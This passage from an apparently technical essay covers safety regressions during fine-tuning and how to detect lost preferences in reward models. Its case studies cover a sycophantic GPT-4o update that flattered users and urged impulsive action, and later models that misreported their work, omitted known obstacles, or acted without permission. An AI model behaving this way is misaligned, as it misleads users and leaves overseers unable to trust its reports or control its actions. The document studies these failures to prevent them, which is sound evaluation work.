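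The policy was fine-tuned on one subject after another, with 5,000 examples per subject. The table shows its safety score, which is the average of its scores for refusing harmful requests, being truthful and avoiding social bias.

| After training on | No protection | 10% safety examples mixed in | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
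| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Without protection, every update made the policy less safe, and the loss per update grew from 13 to 18 points over the first three. With EWC, the policy scored 52.1 after the first three subjects, only 8.5 points better than with no protection. The order of the subjects made little difference, as unprotected training ended between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders of medicine, law and code.

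The average had fallen by 48 points after three subjects. A drop from 100% refusals to none would lower it by only 33 points, so the policy must also have become less truthful or more biased.

That may partly explain why mixing in safety examples did so much worse here than replay did for Alssum and colleagues. Examples of refusals do little to preserve truthfulness. The source of the examples may also matter, since Alssum and colleagues replayed data from the policy's own safety training, while Guo and colleagues started from Meta's finished chat model and used a public safety dataset. Their learning rate was also four times as high.

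SafeAnchor removes most of each new gradient's component along the safety directions. It also penalizes changes in the policy's predictions on 500 safety examples. After each subject, it recomputes the directions and merges them with the stored ones. The gradient projection accounted for most of the improvement, raising the three-subject score from 43.6 to 82.4. Using only the original directions, which had become outdated, lowered the final score from 85.2 to 80.1.

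The method also tests refusals on 200 separate prompts after every subject and retrains on safety examples if the refusal rate is more than 5% below its original level. Comparing with the original matters because if each update were allowed a 5% drop from the previous version, ten updates could remove 40% of the refusals without triggering a warning. However, the test covers only refusals, and it seldom triggered retraining even though the overall safety score ended 6.8% below the original.

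### Making the first training more robust

All these methods depend on whoever does the later fine-tuning to use them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the first training so that ordinary fine-tuning does less damage later. Their method trains a policy $\pi$ to have a high reward even under the worst nearby policy $Q$:

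$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{Q:\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,\pi)\,\le\,\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\,[r(x,y)]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts, limits how far later training may move the policy. The method also keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The inner minimum has a known solution, so training can maximize the following quantity for each prompt without simulating any fine-tuning:

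$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[ e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda} \right]$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how heavily poor answers count, with smaller values giving them more weight. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. Standard training would select the second, which averages 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the second policy is valued at only 0.45, because a small shift could make its bad answers common.

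Sabbaghi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Qwen on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. After further fine-tuning on general instructions or maths, the robust policies refused more harmful requests than policies from standard training. The two Mistral versions scored similarly on the maths task (56.2% and 55.5%), so learning less doesn't explain the difference in refusals.

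The clearest figures come from a test that used no safety data. Policies trained on maths scored 73.0% in maths before they learned to code. Afterwards, the standard policy scored 42.3% and the best robust policy 64.5%, while their coding scores were almost identical. The benefit depended on $\lambda$, and the robust policy with $\lambda = 10$ scored only 44.5%.

The idea resembles Mirzadeh and colleagues' finding that a wide valley in the old loss reduces forgetting, but Sabbaghi and colleagues look for flatness in the policy's behaviour instead of its parameters. In their comparison, an established method that seeks flatness in the parameters also preserved safety better than standard training, though less well than theirs did.

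They also found that larger Qwen models, up to 32 billion parameters, lost less of their safety reward. Guo and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which larger models reverted more strongly to their behaviour before safety training. Nearly all the other policies and guard models in these studies have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well the results apply to much larger models.

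Because the limit on how far a policy can move is an average over prompts, it could still change completely on a rare topic such as nerve gas. The method also treats the reward $r$ as fixed and correct, so if the reward model has lost a safety preference, robust training would only make the resulting bad behaviour harder to remove.

Developers could apply a version of this training to reward models by searching for parameters at which safety margins stay positive after small changes in any direction. None of these studies tested that. This training would need no stored data in later rounds, but it could make the reward model slower to adapt when developers change their guidelines.

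## A withdrawn ChatGPT update and how to detect a lost preference

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI still wanted candid answers, and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The update was therefore a value regression, but probably not a case of forgetting. If the developer changes how the rewards are combined, a policy can lose a preference even though every reward model still ranks the relevant pairs correctly.

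### What changed in the rewards

OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a fuller account later that week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its policies by reinforcement learning against several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, and that this signal had until then kept the model from becoming sycophantic.

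OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights or any training run that left out one of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed. One of the existing reward models may also have got worse, though nothing in either post suggests it.

The arithmetic of a weighted sum shows why no reward model has to forget anything. If the combined reward is $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, the combined margin of a pair is

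$$M = \sum_k w_k\, m_k.$$

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the pair compares a candid answer with a flattering one. The primary signal prefers the candid answer by a margin of 2, and the user-feedback signal prefers the flattering one by 3. If user feedback has a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, then

$$M = 2(1-\alpha) - 3\alpha = 2 - 5\alpha.$$

The last column of the table shows how often the best policy for each combined reward would choose the flattering answer over the candid one. The values come from the formula behind direct preference optimization, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a starting policy that gives the two answers equally often.

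| Weight on user feedback | Combined margin | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 12% |
| 40% | 0.0 | 50% |
| 50% | −0.5 | 73% |

At a weight of 20%, the combined reward still ranks the pair correctly, so accuracy alone would not reveal that flattery is more than six times as common as before.

The balance can also shift while the weights stay the same. Suppose the user-feedback signal has a weight of 20%, and a new round of training triples its margin from −3 to −9, perhaps because the model overfits. The combined margin then falls from 1.0 to −0.2. Each signal still ranks the pair as it did before, but their weighted sum now favours flattery. Replay and curvature penalties would not prevent this, because they protect the individual reward models.

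### Tests that passed

The results of OpenAI's offline tests, including behaviour tests, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive test results, and it released the update.

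The A/B test was weak evidence because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. By contrast, Meta's A/B test of V12 measured activity that the reward models had only estimated, and the test exposed the problem.

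No test in the release process measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that night, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of the model. It later committed to treating personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers.

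Some of this carried over into later releases. In late 2025, OpenAI compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. In September 2026, it cancelled a release partly because the new model was more deceptive.

### Regressions since then

That cancelled model was GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. A change in the balance of rewards could produce this pattern, but so could other changes in training, and the published account doesn't identify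 the cause.

Another regression appeared before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. There, an early variant rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of the complete product would have missed the loss. GPT-4o's changes, by contrast, looked good separately but failed in combination, so developers need to test parts of a system both separately and together.

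OpenAI found other declines in the same model, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests after seeing weaker resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

Reward signals can also teach a habit that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. No evaluation failed, and the habit grew over several versions. Investigators eventually noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in all other responses.

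To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had then spread to answers without that personality, and some of those answers had ended up in later training data. A similar audit would work for a lost preference. A developer who notices that a policy has become less candid can use each reward signal to score candid and flattering answers to the same prompts, and see which signal favours flattery.

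### How OpenAI compares versions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares versions in a table much like the one for measuring forgetting, though it covers policies instead of reward models. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and each score is the share of answers that did not violate OpenAI's rules. Four of the nine categories appear here, with the changes in percentage points.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change from 5.4 | Change from 5.1 |
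|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% | −7.5 | +6.0 |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% | −2.8 | +3.3 |
| Harassment | 70.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% | +3.2 | +11.6 |

GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six of the nine categories, but lower than GPT-5.1 in only two. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.5 is on par with GPT-5.4 and that most of the declines are not statistically significant. It traced the drop on hate to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow the model to answer. A score can therefore fall because of a fault in the test, so someone has to read the failures.

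In a further experiment, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue from the same points in partial records of its staff's coding sessions, with simulated responses from any outside tools. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, nearly always in minor ways. The team sorted the flagged cases into recurring patterns and traced much of the difference to specific behaviors, such as taking action when the user had only asked a question.

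OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on GPT-6 Astra, also describes tests that reuse jailbreaks found in earlier periods, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor.

All these tests examine the policy after it has been trained. Testing the reward model can reveal some of the same problems earlier and with far less computation, because the reward model only has to score existing answers.

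### A test for each new reward model

Before any policy trains against a new reward model, a developer can take the following steps.

1. In every round, set aside some preference pairs before training and freeze them. Sort them by value as well as by round, with separate sets for dangerous requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, candour and so on.
2. Score all the frozen pairs with the new version, the previous version and a fixed early version.
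3. Enter the results in a table of versions and batches like Meta's, with a separate table for each value.
4. For each value, count the pairs that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and read the ones that went wrong.
5. Repeat the comparison with the combined reward, using the exact weights planned for policy training.

Developers should take the list of values from their written guidelines, since a value with no pairs goes untested. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. Scoring a few hundred pairs of candid and flattering answers with the old and new combined rewards might have revealed the shift before training began.

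The comparison should use margins because scores have no fixed zero point. The zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, so subtracting one overall average from each version's scores doesn't make them comparable. Suppose the score of a nerve gas refusal rises from 1 to 4 between versions, while the recipe's score rises from −3 to 3. Someone who tracks only the refusal's score sees an improvement, but its margin over the recipe has fallen from 4 to 1.

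That pair still counts as correct, so the developer should also list the pairs whose margins fell the most. Sorting them by their earlier margins, as in the quartile analysis of sequential preferences, shows whether the confident judgments are weakening. If margins shrink by the same proportion on every subject, the model has probably just become less confident overall, which is less worrying than a drop limited to one value.

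If the updated model misranks none of $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. That is 0.15% for 2,000 pairs but 6% for 50, so a rare topic needs its own set of at least a few hundred pairs. Twenty rewordings of one question add much less information than 20 different questions.

### A one-point drop on 2,000 pairs

Suppose that an update lowers accuracy on 2,000 safety pairs from 95% to 94%. The two versions compare as follows.

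| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

The reward model has lost 60 pairs and gained 40. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only these 100 changed pairs. If the update made losses and gains equally likely, the split between them would behave like 100 tosses of a fair coin. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the test statistic is

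$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{100} = 4.0,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.046. The exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.057, so the evidence is borderline.

An unpaired test treats the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of pairs:

$$z = \frac{0.95 - 0.94}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.945 \times 0.055 / 2000}} \approx 1.4$$

The p-value is now about 0.17, and the developer might dismiss the drop as chance. The unpaired test is less sensitive because it allows for the possibility that one set contains harder pairs than the other, which can't happen when both versions score the same pairs.

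The same one-point drop can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the number of changed pairs. $\chi^2$ is 20 for 20 losses and no gains, which makes chance a very poor explanation, but only 1.05 for 200 losses and 180 gains. A developer who records only the two accuracies can't tell these cases apart.

McNemar's test measures whether losses outnumber gains, so it can miss a safety problem. With 60 losses and 60 gains, $\chi^2$ is zero, even though the reward model now prefers the dangerous answer in 60 pairs that the old version ranked correctly. If those 60 pairs are all about self-harm and the gains are spread over other subjects, the model has a serious new fault. Reading the 60 losses takes perhaps an hour or two and is worth doing for safety data whatever the p-value.

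A significant result also doesn't show that the new preference pairs caused the loss. Two reward models trained on identical data can disagree on some pairs because of the random order of training. To measure this effect, the developer can train the new version twice with different random seeds. If one run loses 60 pairs and gains 40 while the other loses 45 and gains 50, the new data probably didn't cause the loss, and the developer can choose the better run.

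### Many tests and slow drift

A developer who tests 20 values at the 5% level will see at least one spurious change in 64% of rounds, if the results are independent and nothing has really changed. About half of the spurious changes will look like losses. Testing even one value weekly for 50 weeks will produce two or three spurious changes on average.

The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.25%. With 100 changed pairs, the developer would then need at least 66 losses to trigger an alert. But the stricter threshold makes real losses easy to miss. If 60% of changed pairs are losses in the long run, a round with 100 changes will reach 66 losses only about 13% of the time.

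It is better to keep the lenient threshold and treat a result below it as a reason to repeat the test on a second frozen set held in reserve. The chance of a spurious loss on both sets is less than one in 1,000 for each value and round. The reserve set loses reliability slowly because the developer seldom uses it.

Small losses that add up are harder to catch. Suppose each update loses 35 of the 2,000 safety pairs and gains 25. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point and $\chi^2$ is 1.7, which is not statistically significant. After ten such updates, accuracy has fallen from 95% to 90%, although none of the individual tests found a significant change. A direct comparison of the first and latest versions might show 160 losses and 60 gains, for which $\chi^2$ is 45.

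The remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed early one as well as with its predecessor. SafeAnchor does this for refusals by measuring every policy against the original. The early version must not change, so the developer should archive its weights. OpenAI took the comparison values in its GPT-5.5 card from the latest versions of its older models, and it used recent snapshots in the GPT-5.6 card three months later. That is reasonable for showing users how current products compare, but if an older model has drifted since its launch, the comparison will understate the total change.

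Comparing a new version only with a fixed early version can miss a more recent decline. GPT-5.5's self-harm score was 3.3 points above GPT-5.1's but 2.8 points below GPT-5.4's. The developer can catch such declines by also comparing the new version's score on each value with the best earlier score on that value. A few points of apparent decline are normal in this second comparison, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a little too high.

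### When frozen pairs go out of date

Any fixed test set becomes less informative over time. OpenAI replaced its standard safety tests after most models scored close to the maximum, and it swapped its jailbreak benchmark for a harder one with longer conversations. Scores on a new test can't be compared with those of earlier versions unless the developer runs those versions on it too. Archived reward models make this easy, since scoring a few thousand new pairs with each of them takes little computation.

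Frozen pairs can also leak into training. OpenAI's goblins spread partly because the models' outputs became training data for later models, and test prompts could return by the same route. A reward model that has trained on its test pairs will rank them correctly even if it has lost the underlying preference. The developer should search each new batch for close copies of the test pairs and occasionally write new variants. If accuracy holds on the originals but falls on the variants, a leak is likely. Repeatedly using one test set to choose penalty strengths or reward weights has a similar effect, which is another reason to keep some pairs in reserve.

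The most serious limitation is that old pairs contain old answers, so they could not have exposed the problem with Meta's V12. The developer can keep the old prompts, add answers from the current policy in every round, and have annotators compare them. OpenAI does something similar for policies by having a new model write the last reply in real conversations. It warns that the resulting estimates can be significantly biased, because even GPT-5.4's rates differed between real traffic and conversations it had answered again.

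Fresh answers also help to find lost preferences that nobody thought to test for. The developer can score many unlabelled pairs of answers from the current policy with both the old and new combined rewards, then read the pairs on which the two rewards disagree most. If the new reward often prefers the more flattering answer, this will show up even without a test set for sycophancy.

Finally, a pair that turns "wrong" may have an outdated label, which blind relabelling can reveal. In the example with 2,000 pairs, suppose that current annotators relabel all 100 changed pairs and reverse 15 of the 60 losses and 2 of the 40 gains. Removing those 17 pairs leaves 45 losses and 38 gains, and $\chi^2$ falls from 4.0 to 0.6. Most of the overall decline therefore came from a change in the guidelines. The 45 confirmed losses still reflect preferences that the developer wants and the new reward model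 lacks, so they should go into the next round's training data, and new pairs should replace them in the test set.

The annotators should also relabel a random sample of the 1,840 pairs that both versions ranked correctly. If the guidelines have changed, some of those labels will be outdated too, and on those pairs the reward model has the opposite problem of keeping a preference the developer has abandoned.
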